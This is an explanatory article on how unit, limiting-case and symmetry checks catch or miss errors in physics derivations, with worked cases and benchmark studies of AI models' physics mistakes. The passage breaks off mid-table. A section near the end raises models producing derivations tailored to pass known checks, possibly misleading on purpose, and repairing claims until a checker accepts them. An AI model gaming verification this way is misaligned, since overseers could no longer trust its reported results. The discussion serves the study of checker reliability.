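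A difference in unit systems can make a correct derivation appear to fail the Thomson limit, the low-energy test for light scattering off a charged particle. With ħ = c = 1, the effective target area is 8πe⁴/(3m²) in Gaussian units and e⁴/(6πm²) in Heaviside–Lorentz units. Both are correct, though the first looks 158 times larger. To compare them, the verifier can write both in terms of the fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, which equals e² in Gaussian units and e²/4π in Heaviside–Lorentz units. Both areas become 8πα²/(3m²). If a result still differs from this by factors of 4π, it contains an error.

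Logarithms can break the unit rules one at a time and obey them together. For a gas of N single atoms of mass m in a volume V, the entropy divided by Nk is

ln V − ln N + (3/2) ln m + (3/2) ln(kT) − 3 ln ħ + a pure number.

Almost every logarithm here contains a quantity with units. To check the whole expression, multiply each quantity's exponent vector by the number in front of its logarithm, and add:

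| Term | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln V | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (3/2) ln m | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (3/2) ln(kT) | 3/2 | 3 | −3 |
| −3 ln ħ | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the term were −2 ln ħ, the sum would be (1, 2, −1) and the formula would be dimensionally wrong. Some textbooks stop after the temperature term and write "+ constant". The constant then has the missing units, and it cancels in the difference between two entropies of the same gas.

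### Limits taken in different orders

The falling body with drag has acceleration g e^(−bt/m), which approaches g if the drag b goes to zero first, but zero if t goes to infinity first. So "late times with negligible drag" has no single right answer, and a verifier who expects g will reject a correct formula for the steady state. The verifier can remove the ambiguity by stating whether bt/m is small or large.

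A well-known case in research concerns gravity. General relativity corresponds to a massless graviton, so a theory with a very light graviton ought to give nearly the same predictions. In 1970 van Dam and Veltman, and independently Zakharov, found that it does not. Babichev and Deffayet (2013), in *An introduction to the Vainshtein mechanism*, give the calculation in linear theory, which drops all products of the gravitational field with itself. At distances much shorter than the graviton's range, the attraction between two sources is proportional to

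A − B/2 for a massless graviton, and A − B/3 for a massive one.

A combines the energies, momenta and pressures of the two sources. B is the first source's energy minus its pressures in the three directions, multiplied by the same quantity for the second source. For slow bodies, the pressures are negligible and A = B. For light, the pressures add up to the energy, so B = 0.

| Attraction, with A = 1 | Massless | Very light | Very light, with the force between slow bodies matched |
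|---|---|---|---|
| Two slow bodies | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A slow body and light | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The last column is necessary because physicists obtain Newton's constant by measuring the force between slow bodies. The massive theory has to reproduce that force, so its constant must be 3/4 of the measured value. Light then bends only three quarters as much, by 1.31 arcseconds instead of 1.75 at the edge of the Sun. The 1/3 does not depend on the graviton's mass, so making the mass smaller does not change this result.

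According to *Infrared-modified gravities and massive gravitons* (2008), the massless limit is smooth for a particle like the photon, so the photon case gives no reason to expect the graviton's discontinuity. A massive graviton has five spin states and a massless one has two. *Theoretical Aspects of Massive Gravity* (2011) traces the discontinuity to one of the extra states, which still attracts slow matter however small the graviton's mass. The formula for the massive graviton also contains a 1/m² term that seems to blow up in the limit, but it drops out because energy and momentum are conserved.

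Kogan, Mouslopoulos and Papazoglou, in *The m→0 limit for massive graviton in dS4 and AdS4*, showed that the answer also depends on the order of two limits. They put the graviton in a curved universe, where a parameter H measures the curvature. If the curvature is negative, the number in front of B at short distances is

(3 + x)/(3(2 + x)), with x = (m/H)².

When m and H both go to zero, this becomes 1/2 if m shrinks faster and 1/3 if H does. Only the first case recovers general relativity.

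For light passing the Sun, Vainshtein's 1972 argument is more important. The linear approximation fails much further from the Sun for a massive graviton than in general relativity. De Rham and colleagues estimate the distance as the cube root of r_S λ², where r_S is about 3 km for the Sun and λ is the graviton's range. This is about 10 million km for a mass of 10⁻²⁰ electronvolts, and it grows as the mass shrinks. At 1.2 × 10⁻²² electronvolts, the upper bound from the first gravitational-wave detection, it is about 200 million km, which is beyond Earth's orbit. Light grazing the Sun is therefore deep inside the region where the three-quarters result does not apply.

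Vainshtein did not show that a solution near the Sun joins the linear one far away, and Boulware and Deser soon objected to this gap. Proof that the two join was still recent in 2013, according to Babichev and Deffayet, and it works for only some versions of the theory. *On the Vainshtein mechanism in the minimal model of massive gravity* (2014) finds a version in which the mechanism fails around a static, spherical body. De Rham and colleagues nevertheless regard the discontinuity as an artifact of linear theory and reject the argument that it proves the graviton's mass is exactly zero.

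A model that derives the factor of three quarters from linear theory has therefore done the derivation correctly, even though its formula fails the massless-limit check. But it would be a mistake to apply the formula to the Sun without stating where linear theory holds.

### Gauge-dependent steps and anomalies

A symmetry check on an intermediate line can produce a false alarm, as with the gas pressure, a single light-scattering diagram or a potential. A model may describe a uniform magnetic field B along z by the potential (0, Bx, 0), which singles out the y direction and the plane x = 0, although the field is the same everywhere. The potential (−By/2, Bx/2, 0) describes the same field. For a particle of charge q and mass m moving across the field, both potentials give the energies ħqB(n + ½)/m, where n is a whole number. If repeating the calculation with the second potential gave different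 energies, there would be a real error.

Some symmetries of the classical equations do not hold in the quantum theory, which physicists call an anomaly. A theory of massless quarks and gluons contains no mass or length, and its coupling is a pure number, so classically a ratio of two collision rates should be the same at all energies. In the quantum theory, the coupling falls as the energy rises, so a correct formula for the ratio can depend on energy and fail the classical check.

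The neutral pion's decay into two photons is the standard example. A symmetry of the equations for massless quarks would forbid this decay, and the small masses of the real quarks would allow it only slowly. In 1969 Adler, and separately Bell and Jackiw, showed that quantum effects break this symmetry. The resulting decay rate is α²m³/(64π³f²) in natural units, where m is the pion's mass and f is a constant of about 92 MeV measured from another pion decay. This gives 7.8 eV, close to the measured rate.

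Calling a failed check an anomaly isn't enough to excuse it, because an anomaly has a definite size that the verifier can look up. An anomaly can't excuse a failure of gauge invariance at all, because it would make the theory inconsistent. In the Standard Model, the contributions of different particles to gauge anomalies cancel. This requires, among other conditions, that the electric charges in each family add up to zero: −1 for the electron, 0 for the neutrino, and 2/3 − 1/3 for the two quarks, counted three times because each quark comes in three colours. If an AI model left out the colours, the sum would be −2/3, and the failed gauge check would point to a real mistake.

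### Gluon amplitudes that textbooks set to zero

In all these cases, the expected result was correct under some conditions, but the verifier applied it where those conditions didn't hold. A recent example is the gluon amplitudes that Guevara and colleagues calculated with GPT-5.2 Pro, where the expected result was a textbook theorem.

A gluon's spin can point along its motion or against it, which physicists call plus and minus helicity. According to textbooks, if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at tree level, meaning in diagrams without closed loops. Every term in the amplitude multiplies the n polarization vectors with one another or with momenta. One can choose the gauge so that the product of any two polarization vectors is zero, so a nonzero term would have to pair each vector with its own momentum. Each term has at most n − 2 momenta, too few for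 the n vectors, so every term vanishes.

Guevara and colleagues point out that this choice of gauge can require dividing by zero. The momentum of a massless particle factors into two pairs of numbers, and the polarization vectors contain a denominator that is zero when two gluons have proportional first pairs. If all the gluons have proportional first pairs, which Guevara and colleagues call a half-collinear arrangement, the vectors become infinite and the argument doesn't apply. Such an arrangement requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time directions. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) confirm in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that the amplitudes do vanish for real momenta in ordinary spacetime, so the textbook value holds in every real collision.

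A verifier who compared the new formula with that value would have rejected it, and two further checks would have appeared to confirm the rejection. A numerical test with random momenta would return zero each time, because such momenta are practically never half-collinear. BCFW recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, would also return zero. Brandhuber and colleagues explain that it discards exactly the part of the amplitude that remains when the momenta are half-collinear.

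The formula would even fail a routine unit check if the verifier didn't account for the paper's convention for polarization vectors. These vectors are normally dimensionless, but in Guevara and colleagues' convention each positive-helicity gluon's vector has mass dimension 1 and the negative-helicity gluon's has −1. Together they add n − 2 to the amplitude's mass dimension, making it −2 instead of the usual −n.

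Instead of relying on the textbook value, the researchers calculated with the Berends–Giele recursion, which they also used for their check by hand, and kept the small imaginary terms that other methods drop. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), they worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these results for the case where one gluon decays into the others, then guessed the general formula. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that the proof took the internal model 12 hours, and that the physicists then spent a week going through it and checking the calculations.

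The symmetry tests cannot distinguish the new formula from the textbook value of zero, because zero passes all of them. Weinberg's theorem for a gluon whose energy goes to zero provides a check that can. In that limit, the four-gluon amplitude is the three-gluon amplitude multiplied by a factor that includes ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁), which is 1 or −1 whenever the two signs agree. The three-gluon amplitude was already known to be nonzero in the half-collinear case, so the four-gluon amplitude cannot always vanish there, and the textbook value fails the check.

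Other physicists have since reached parts of the result by different methods. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) recalculates several of the amplitudes in another gauge and gets the same results. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) starts from a curved spacetime and recovers one of the expected contributions. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues extended the result to gravity in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), but this is weaker support because the same team relied on the same gap in the textbook argument.

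### When the reference is wrong

An answer key can also be wrong for the case it describes. Ansari and colleagues audited physics benchmarks to measure how often this happens. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four benchmarks, and the original graders rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers.

| Cause of the rejection | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
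| Faulty question or reference solution | 143 | 57% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38% |
| Genuine error by the model | 12 | 5% |

The count of 12 is approximate. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the answers and disagreed about 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment by an AI. Because they examined only rejected answers, they could not find wrong answers that matched a wrong key. Even if all 22 disputed cases were model errors on top of the 12, the model would be at fault in only 34 of 250.

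A correct derivation can fail a check because the check is faulty or the problem leaves a convention unstated. In one benchmark, the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal (about 0.136P). A problem in the CritPt benchmark involved finding the energy of a grid of quantum magnets, but didn't specify whether the spins were Pauli matrices or half of them. Both conventions are common, and the energies differ by a factor of four. Experts found defects in 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they examined.

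These checks can also expose errors in reference solutions. One key gave −√2 for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which cannot be negative because no cosine exceeds 1. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. According to another key, a mass on a spring can never return to its rest position sooner with less than critical damping, the minimum that prevents overshooting. This fails in the limit of zero damping, where a mass released from rest passes through the rest position after a quarter of a period. With critical damping, it only approaches that position. Experts who write new problems also make such mistakes, as some reference solutions in *TheoPhysEval* show.

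These shares come from answer keys, and nobody has measured how often the expected value in a limiting-case check is wrong. A verifier who takes that value from memory has probably checked it less carefully than benchmark developers check their answer keys.

Some failures remain after the first three steps. In a question about electrons on a lattice, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted in all four attempts that the system was superconducting. The question allowed the hopping strength, which controls how easily electrons move between sites, to be zero. At zero the electrons cannot move, so the system cannot superconduct. The answer key was right, no convention was in dispute, and the limit lay within the stated range, so the error was the model's.

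## Errors that pass all three checks

In 1911 Albert Einstein calculated how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. For light that passes a mass M at distance b, the angle came out as

2GM/(c²b),

where c is the speed of light. At the edge of the Sun this is about 0.87 arcseconds with modern constants, although Einstein's own figure, according to *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020), was 0.83. Four years later, general relativity gave 4GM/(c²b), or about 1.75 arcseconds. The 1911 formula is too small by a factor of 2 at every mass and distance, and it passes all three checks.

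The derivation is short, and each step follows from the one before:

1. Clocks run slow near a mass. At distance r from the Sun's centre, they lose a fraction GM/(c²r) of their rate.
2. For a distant observer, light near the Sun therefore slows down by the same fraction.
3. The side of a light wave nearer the Sun lags behind the other side, so the wave turns towards the Sun. Adding up the turning along the whole path gives 2GM/(c²b).

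The formulas GM/(c²b), 4GM/(c²b) and 1,000GM/(c²b) for the angle by which the Sun bends light all pass the three checks. GM and c²b both have units of m³/s², so each formula gives a pure number, as an angle should be. In each, the bending vanishes if the mass M goes to zero or the light passes at a very large distance b, and it is the same on every side of the Sun.

The mistake is a premise that none of the steps mentions, namely that gravity affects clocks but leaves the geometry of space alone. *Weak gravitational lensing* (2016) explains that in general relativity gravity curves space as well as time, which doubles the bending. Physicists write the general result as

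(1 + γ) × 2GM/(c²b),

where γ measures how much space curves. The 1911 calculation amounts to γ = 0, and general relativity has γ = 1. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) points out that rival theories of gravity agree on the first part of the bending but can differ on the second. The reduced bending that linear theory gives for a very light graviton, three quarters of the usual value, corresponds to γ = 1/2. Units, limits and symmetry allow any value of γ.

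Two further tests would have supported the wrong answer. In general relativity, a body that passes the Sun at speed v turns through an angle 2GM(1 + v²/c²)/(v²b). For slow bodies this reduces to Newton's result, 2GM/(v²b), and setting v = c in Newton's result gives the 1911 formula. The 1911 formula therefore agrees with the known Newtonian limit, because the missing v²/c² term matters only near the speed of light. It also agrees with Johann Soldner's 1801 calculation, which gave 0.84 arcseconds by treating light as particles that obey Newton's law. Einstein probably did not know of that work, but both calculations left out the curvature of space.

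Only a measurement could decide between the two values for the Sun's deflection of starlight. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) recounts that by the solar eclipse of May 29, 1919, astronomers were calling the smaller value the Newtonian prediction. The photographs from that eclipse supported the larger value.

### Which check catches which error

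In the table below, "caught" means the formula fails a properly applied check, and "missed" means it normally passes. "Sometimes" means the outcome depends on the case. The table leaves out compensating mistakes and formulas that are wrong only between their limits, which earlier sections cover.

| Error | Units | Limits | Symmetry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong power of a quantity with units | caught | sometimes | sometimes | The units change with the power, though natural units can hide this |
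| Missing term | missed | sometimes | sometimes | The other terms still match; a limit helps only if the missing term matters there |
| Wrong relative sign | missed | sometimes | sometimes | Signs have no units, but gauge invariance can fix the sign between two terms |
| Wrong overall sign | missed | sometimes | missed | The verifier needs a limit in which the direction of the result is known |
| Wrong dimensionless factor in front | missed | sometimes | missed | The verifier needs a limit with a known value other than zero |
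| Wrong convention | sometimes | sometimes | missed | A missing ε₀ changes the units, but a stray 4π does not |
| Law used outside its range | missed | sometimes | sometimes | The law keeps its units everywhere, so the test has to be where the law breaks down |
| Formula copied from another system | missed | sometimes | sometimes | The formula was right for the old system, and similar systems share many limits |
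| Right answer to a different question | sometimes | sometimes | missed | Giving m² for m changes the units, but using the wrong starting data does not |

Limits can help catch every kind of error here, but how much they help depends on what the verifier knows. In the starlight example, the formula had to go to zero in each of the obvious limits, and it would still do so if it were doubled or had its sign reversed. One limit with a known nonzero value, such as free fall for a dropped body, rules out both a wrong overall sign and a wrong factor.

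### A copied formula and a leftover logarithm

In Schwartz's project, Claude copied a factorization formula from another system, and the part for jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, was wrong. The formula splits the prediction into one function for the initial high-energy collision, others for the jets, and another for low-energy radiation.

Everything later in the draft followed from this formula, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the jets were the problem. Claude fixed it after a two-sentence prompt to derive a new jet function from first principles.

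The stray ln(4π) came from the step that removes infinities. In these calculations, each infinite pole 1/ε comes with the same two constants, one of which is ln(4π), or about 2.53. The standard procedure subtracts both constants along with the pole. If someone mishandles the subtraction, ln(4π) stays in the answer.

The formula used earlier to test independence of the renormalization scale, R = a + a²[b ln(μ²/Q²) + c], shows how large such an error can be. With a = 0.1, b = 0.61, c = 1 and μ = Q, the correct value of R is 0.110. A leftover b ln(4π) inside the bracket raises it to 0.125, 14% too high. The wrong result passes the unit check because the extra term is a pure number, the weak-coupling limit because the term becomes negligible as the coupling a goes to zero, and the scale test because the term doesn't vary with μ.

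This was one of the terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed.

Another mistake in the same project was easier to catch. Claude's draft asserted, without a derivation, that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz asked for the calculation from scratch, Claude found that the increase depends on the square of the radiation's momentum perpendicular to the plane of the other particles. Checking units does not distinguish the two formulas if every momentum is written as a fraction of the collision energy, but checking the case where all the particles fly in one plane does. In that case C cannot exceed 3/4, however many particles there are, yet the asserted formula would push it above 3/4.

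### A minus sign from the spring formula

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that got full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad in all five runs. The model came out after the competition and may have seen the problems in training. For one of the three problems, the system wrote four separate attempts at each part and merged them in pairs. Huang read all 20 attempts per part from the five runs, looking for errors that the merging had removed.

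In one part, the task was to find the tension T on a mass displaced by a distance X. The correct result is

T ≈ 4S₁S₂ρgX/(S₁ + S₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are areas and ρ is a density. The force points in the direction of the displacement, so it pushes the mass further away. Five of the 20 attempts had an extra minus sign, which turns the force into one that pulls the mass back.

The wrong formula still has the units of a force. The force still vanishes when X or either area is zero, stays the same when the areas are swapped, and reverses when X is reversed. A verifier would have to know that the mass's position is unstable in order to see the error.

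Huang suspects that the model added the minus sign because it had seen many spring problems, where a force proportional to a displacement usually has one. The next part of the problem supports this explanation. The model only had to copy the correct result from the previous part, but 5 of 20 attempts again added a minus sign.

A test in pure mathematics also suggests that carelessness with signs was not the cause. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) counts sign errors in determinant calculations, which require tracking many alternating signs but involve no familiar physical formula that would suggest the wrong one. Of the 270 errors it found, 221 came from the four models in the weakest group and none from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

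Gemini also once dropped a constant factor while copying its own earlier result. Merging removed this error and all the wrong signs. Whenever the model compared two solutions with opposite signs, it chose the correct one.

The official solutions contained an error that a unit check does catch. For a length h, one of them gave

h = (3t²/2a⁴) √(σ³/(ρ³g)),

where t is a time, a is a length and σ is a surface tension. Since σ/ρ has units of m³/s², the right-hand side is a pure number. The correct formula, 3σ²t²/(2a⁴ρ²g), is a length. Huang had found no public mention of the mistake.

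### How often models make each kind of error

The most detailed error counts are already old. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 520 problems about the physics of solids and liquids, mostly at graduate level. The best model, Grok 4, got about 28% right. GPT-4o compared the other 17 models' wrong answers with the reference solutions and gave each one or more error labels, for a total of 6,476.

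| Label | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept or physical model | 3,763 | 58% |
| Mathematical or logical error | 1,672 | 26% |
| Broken or incomplete output | 420 | 6% |
| Misunderstood task | 411 | 6% |
| Inconsistent notation | 93 | 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 58 | 1% |
| Units or dimensions | 49 | 1% |
| Unjustified approximation | 10 | under 1% |

Unit errors made up less than 2% of the labels for every model. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, is unusual in counting unit errors and sign errors separately. It found almost no unit errors and found sign errors in only two models.

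A dimensional check could catch more than the 49 errors labelled as dimensional, because a wrong power from bad algebra would probably be labelled a mathematical error. The labels are also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a grader, its scores correlated with those of human experts at only 0.56.

One problem in the set shows what the mathematical label can hide. A heavy particle of mass M decays into two identical particles of mass m, and μ is the strength of the interaction. The correct lifetime is

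τ = 8πM²/(μ²√(M² − 4m²)).

Two models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote 32π instead of 8π. Because the two decay products are identical, there are two ways to match them to the interaction. This doubles the amplitude and makes the decay four times faster, but o3's solution left out the doubling. The wrong lifetime has the right units and, as it should, becomes infinite when μ goes to zero and when M falls to 2m. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right answer and checked the units at the end, but 32π would have passed the same check.

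### How errors change as models improve

Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort the wrong answers in their October 2026 test by main cause, and compared the stronger half of their models with the weaker half.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23% | 47% |
| Slip in the calculation | 22% | 19% |
| Familiar result or convention instead of the one required | 23% | 13% |
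| Answer missing or not what the problem asked for | 32% | 21% |

These percentages are shares of the failures, and the stronger models failed rarely. Judging by their accuracy, the stronger half of the models gave only about 70 wrong answers in total, so a few answers could shift the percentages noticeably. Some failures in the last row were not physics errors. Sonnet 5, for example, found the correct solutions to one problem but did not put them in the box that the instructions required.

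From the weaker models to the stronger, the share of failures caused by wrong physics halves, while the share caused by using a familiar result where it doesn't apply nearly doubles. These errors are hard to catch because the familiar result is correct in the textbook's setting. In one case, a model derived a quantity in the convention that the problem specified, then reversed its sign to match the textbook convention. Schwartz saw Claude return repeatedly to textbook conventions, even after it had written down the ones it was supposed to use.

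Errors in the physics itself can be easier to catch. One problem in the same study concerned a theory in which each vertex, a point where particles interact, joins two fermion lines to one line of a massive vector particle. GPT-5.6-Luna had to find a number D that shows how badly a diagram diverges at high momentum. Each internal vector line ends on two vertices, but the model counted it as if it ended on one. With V vertices, A external vector lines and F external fermion lines, its result in d dimensions was

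D = d + (d − 1)V − dA − (d − 1)F/2.

For a single vertex, V = 1, A = 1 and F = 2, so D = 0. This is correct because the diagram has no loop, so nothing can diverge. But if two fermions exchange one vector particle, V = 2, A = 0 and F = 4, and the formula gives D = d. That diagram has no loop either, so D should again be zero. The single-vertex case does not reveal the error because it has no internal vector line.

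On other benchmarks, too, wrong physics causes more failures than calculation errors do. In *PRL-Bench* (2026), wrong formulas or concepts account for roughly 45–55% of most models' errors, and calculation errors for about 20–30%. Models often picked a theoretical template that only partly matched the problem. In *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) classified 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to olympiad problems. They attributed 31% to misreading the physical situation, 25% to misapplying laws, 18% to errors in algebra or symbols, and 6% to numerical errors.

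The most common type of error differs from model to model. When *PHYRD* asked models to derive published results, 29 of GLM-5.2's 47 wrong parts were calculation errors, including signs and coefficients. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 of 31 were incomplete or unsupported, for example because the model stated a result without the derivation the problem asked for. *PHYRD* notes that a computation can correct a wrong coefficient but cannot supply a missing argument. The three checks cannot supply one either, and a result stated without its derivation may well pass all of them.

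### Research problems with few failures left

A typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert up to a day. The agents could search the web and run programs, and each attempted every problem once.

| Model | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

No agent solved the problem that GPT-6-Astra missed, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Opus also failed three other problems. On one, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified, so it solved the paper's problem instead. On another, it drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. On the third, it kept reaching its output limit and gave no valid answer.

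A derivation that solves the equations correctly but uses the wrong initial conditions passes the unit and symmetry checks, as well as any limiting-case check in which the initial conditions don't matter. An error about a series' convergence might be easier to find, since one can add more terms and see how quickly the total settles.

The weaker agents made some errors that an expert would have noticed at once. One problem concerned a black string, an extended relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. Gemini and GLM used unchanged formulas from a published paper on the five-dimensional case. Because the problem fixed the temperature at 1/(2π), the answer was a pure number, and a unit check could not catch the error. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the mistake carried through the set. This is a large part of why it solved fewer problems with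 web access than without.

Several more of GPT-6-Astra's answers seemed wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Comparing the two sets of answers would not have revealed an error that an expert and the agent had both made.

### What share the three checks could have caught

The data from Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many errors the three checks would catch. Apart from answers that were missing or not what the problem asked for, the stronger models' failures are split almost equally among wrong physics, calculation slips and familiar results. If the checks catch none of the familiar results and between a quarter and a half of the other two groups, they would catch about 16–33% of the stronger models' errors and 21–42% of the weaker models'.

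The assumption that the three checks catch a quarter to a half of errors is a guess. Among the AI errors worked through above, testing a quick special case exposed two: the energy dependence of the C-parameter and GPT-5.6-Luna's miscounted lines. Most of the others would have passed the checks. Researchers chose these cases because they were instructive, so the cases are not a fair sample.

The published categories do not allow a better estimate, because they describe why an answer is wrong, not which check it would fail. The miscounted lines were a conceptual error that a limiting-case check catches, while the factor of 4 in the lifetime was a mathematical error that passes all three checks. Most studies also group together errors that the checks handle very differently. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* puts algebra mistakes, wrong signs and missing factors in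 a single category. If its analyser returns the label "sign error", a later step replaces it with "mathematical".

The true share for strong models may be nearer the low end, because these models may already check units and simple limits before answering. A physicist could measure the share directly in a small project by applying the three checks to the roughly 70 wrong answers from the stronger models, without looking at the reference solutions, and counting how many fail.

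## Derivations built to pass the checks

Such a count would apply only to mistakes that models make by accident. Someone who knew the checks in advance could always submit a wrong formula that passes them, such as the doubled force law, and the detection rate would drop to zero. Any fixed, known set of checks allows this unless only one answer can pass.

A wrong derivation can end up tailored to the checks in three ways. Researchers plant errors to measure how well a checker works. Training or repeated attempts can favour derivations that pass, without anyone intending to mislead. A model might also mislead on purpose.

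### Planted errors in real papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Eighty-seven of the errors were mathematical. A language model proposed each change, and a program confirmed that the altered paper still compiled. AI reviewers then read the altered papers, along with clean copies to measure false alarms.

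The researchers graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. The grades do not match what a cheap check would find:

| Planted error | Grade | Result of a cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4x instead of 1 + 2x, where x is proportional to a field | subtle | passes units and the limit of zero field |
| A sum of terms with n² in the denominator starts at n = 0 instead of n = 1 | subtle | fails: the first term divides by zero |
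| A product of many signals instead of their sum | clear | fails units, if the signals have any |
| γ² = 1/√(1 − v²) instead of 1/(1 − v²) | blatant | passes units and both obvious limits |
| A mass added to a pure number | blatant | fails units |

In the fourth row, v is a speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and γ is the factor by which a moving clock runs slow. Both formulas give 1 at rest and become infinite at the speed of light. Telling them apart requires expanding to order v² for small v, where the right formula is approximately 1 + v² and the wrong one 1 + v²/2.

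Detection did not rise steadily with the grade either. On the astrophysics papers, the ten more capable reviewers found on average 47% of the subtle mathematical errors, 40% of the clear ones and 59% of the blatant ones. With only 42 such errors, chance could account for the dip.

The share of mathematical errors found in the astrophysics papers, given in the table, depended heavily on the instructions. The shortest prompt asked only for a referee report, the middle one named four kinds of error to look for, and the longest gave detailed procedures. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, used Claude Opus 4.7 here.

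| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5% | 52.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Code | 19.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The middle prompt also produced more false alarms than the shortest one. For the three single models, 17–27% of flags on clean astrophysics papers were wrong, compared with 1–9% for the shortest prompt. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics.

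One of the reviewers was Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built. Its mathematics module compares units, runs computer algebra and tests formulas at ten random points. It also compares equations that a paper states without proof with their standard forms, because a derivation can follow correctly from a wrong starting equation. Skepthical found 31 of the 42 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but its mathematics module identified only 7 of them. Most of the others came from models that read the whole paper. Claude sorted the detections in a single pass, so the split is approximate. The mathematics module also classified which mathematical flags on clean papers were false, so those false-alarm rates are less certain.

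For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set out to plant errors that are hard to find. They had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. They then asked each model to find its own errors and discarded those it found. Only 7% of GPT 5's errors survived this and the earlier filters. In the final set of 713 altered papers, the best model, GPT 5, identified a faulty passage with its first guess 9% of the time, within three guesses 19% and within ten 39%.

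Those are 2025 models, and the filter keeps the rates low by design, so the rates do not show how often a current model finds an ordinary mistake. GPT 5 found 31% of its own surviving errors within ten guesses, after missing all of them before. The final scoring was more generous than the filter's, but variation between runs probably helped too. Running the same checker a second time can therefore be worthwhile.

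*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) also tested reviewers on logical errors planted in machine-learning papers. Its system found 27% of the errors, and the best competing system found 21%.

A planted change may be harmless, so someone has to confirm that it is an error. In a sample that Xi and colleagues had people check, 53 of Gemini's 59 errors and 57 of GPT 5's 59 were valid. A paper may also contain a real mistake that nobody planted, and *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* warns that automatic scoring would count finding it as a false alarm. It adds that a checker who knows a paper contains an error only has to search for it. In an ordinary review, the checker must also judge whether there is anything to report.

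### Errors chosen to pass all three checks

None of these studies plants errors that pass all three checks: units, limiting cases and symmetry. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* generated wrong steps that passed a unit comparison, but did not select them for their limits or symmetries. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* recommends using errors that are self-consistent but physically wrong instead of random sign flips. Those errors come closer, but they may still fail a limiting case.

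An experiment could fill the gap as follows:

1. Physicists collect 100 correct derivations and write down the unit, limiting-case and symmetry checks that a careful verifier would run on each.
2. They prepare two wrong versions of every derivation. One contains an error chosen without regard to the checks. The other contains an error that they keep only if the final formula passes all of them. Other physicists confirm that both versions are wrong.
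3. Verifiers receive a mixture of correct and wrong derivations without knowing the proportions.
4. Each verifier runs the listed checks first, then limits of their own choice, then a numerical test at a random point, and finally reads the steps. The physicists record when each error comes to light and how long that took.

The listed checks would catch none of the errors in the second group, because those derivations are built to pass them. The useful results would be how many of those errors the later stages catch, how long they take and how many false alarms they raise. With 100 derivations in a group, a detection rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

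### Repairing claims until they pass

An answer can also pass a check because the model kept trying until one did. In *DualityCert*, Yu (2026) measured how much retrying helps, using the program mentioned earlier that tests whether two gauge theories describe the same physics at low energies. Physicists call such a pair dual, and the two theories can have different particles and even different forces.

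Each particle carries a certain charge, and one of the program's tests checks that the cubes of all these charges add up to the same total in both theories. The table shows this calculation for a well-known pair of theories with five kinds of quark. The quarks come in three colours in one theory, as in nature, and two in the other.

| Particles | Three colours | Two colours |
|---|---|---|
| Partners of the force carriers | 8 × 1³ = 8 | 3 × 1³ = 3 |
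| Quarks and antiquarks | 30 × (−3/5)³ = −6.48 | 20 × (−2/5)³ = −1.28 |
| Mesons | none | 25 × (−1/5)³ = −0.20 |
| Total | 1.52 | 1.52 |

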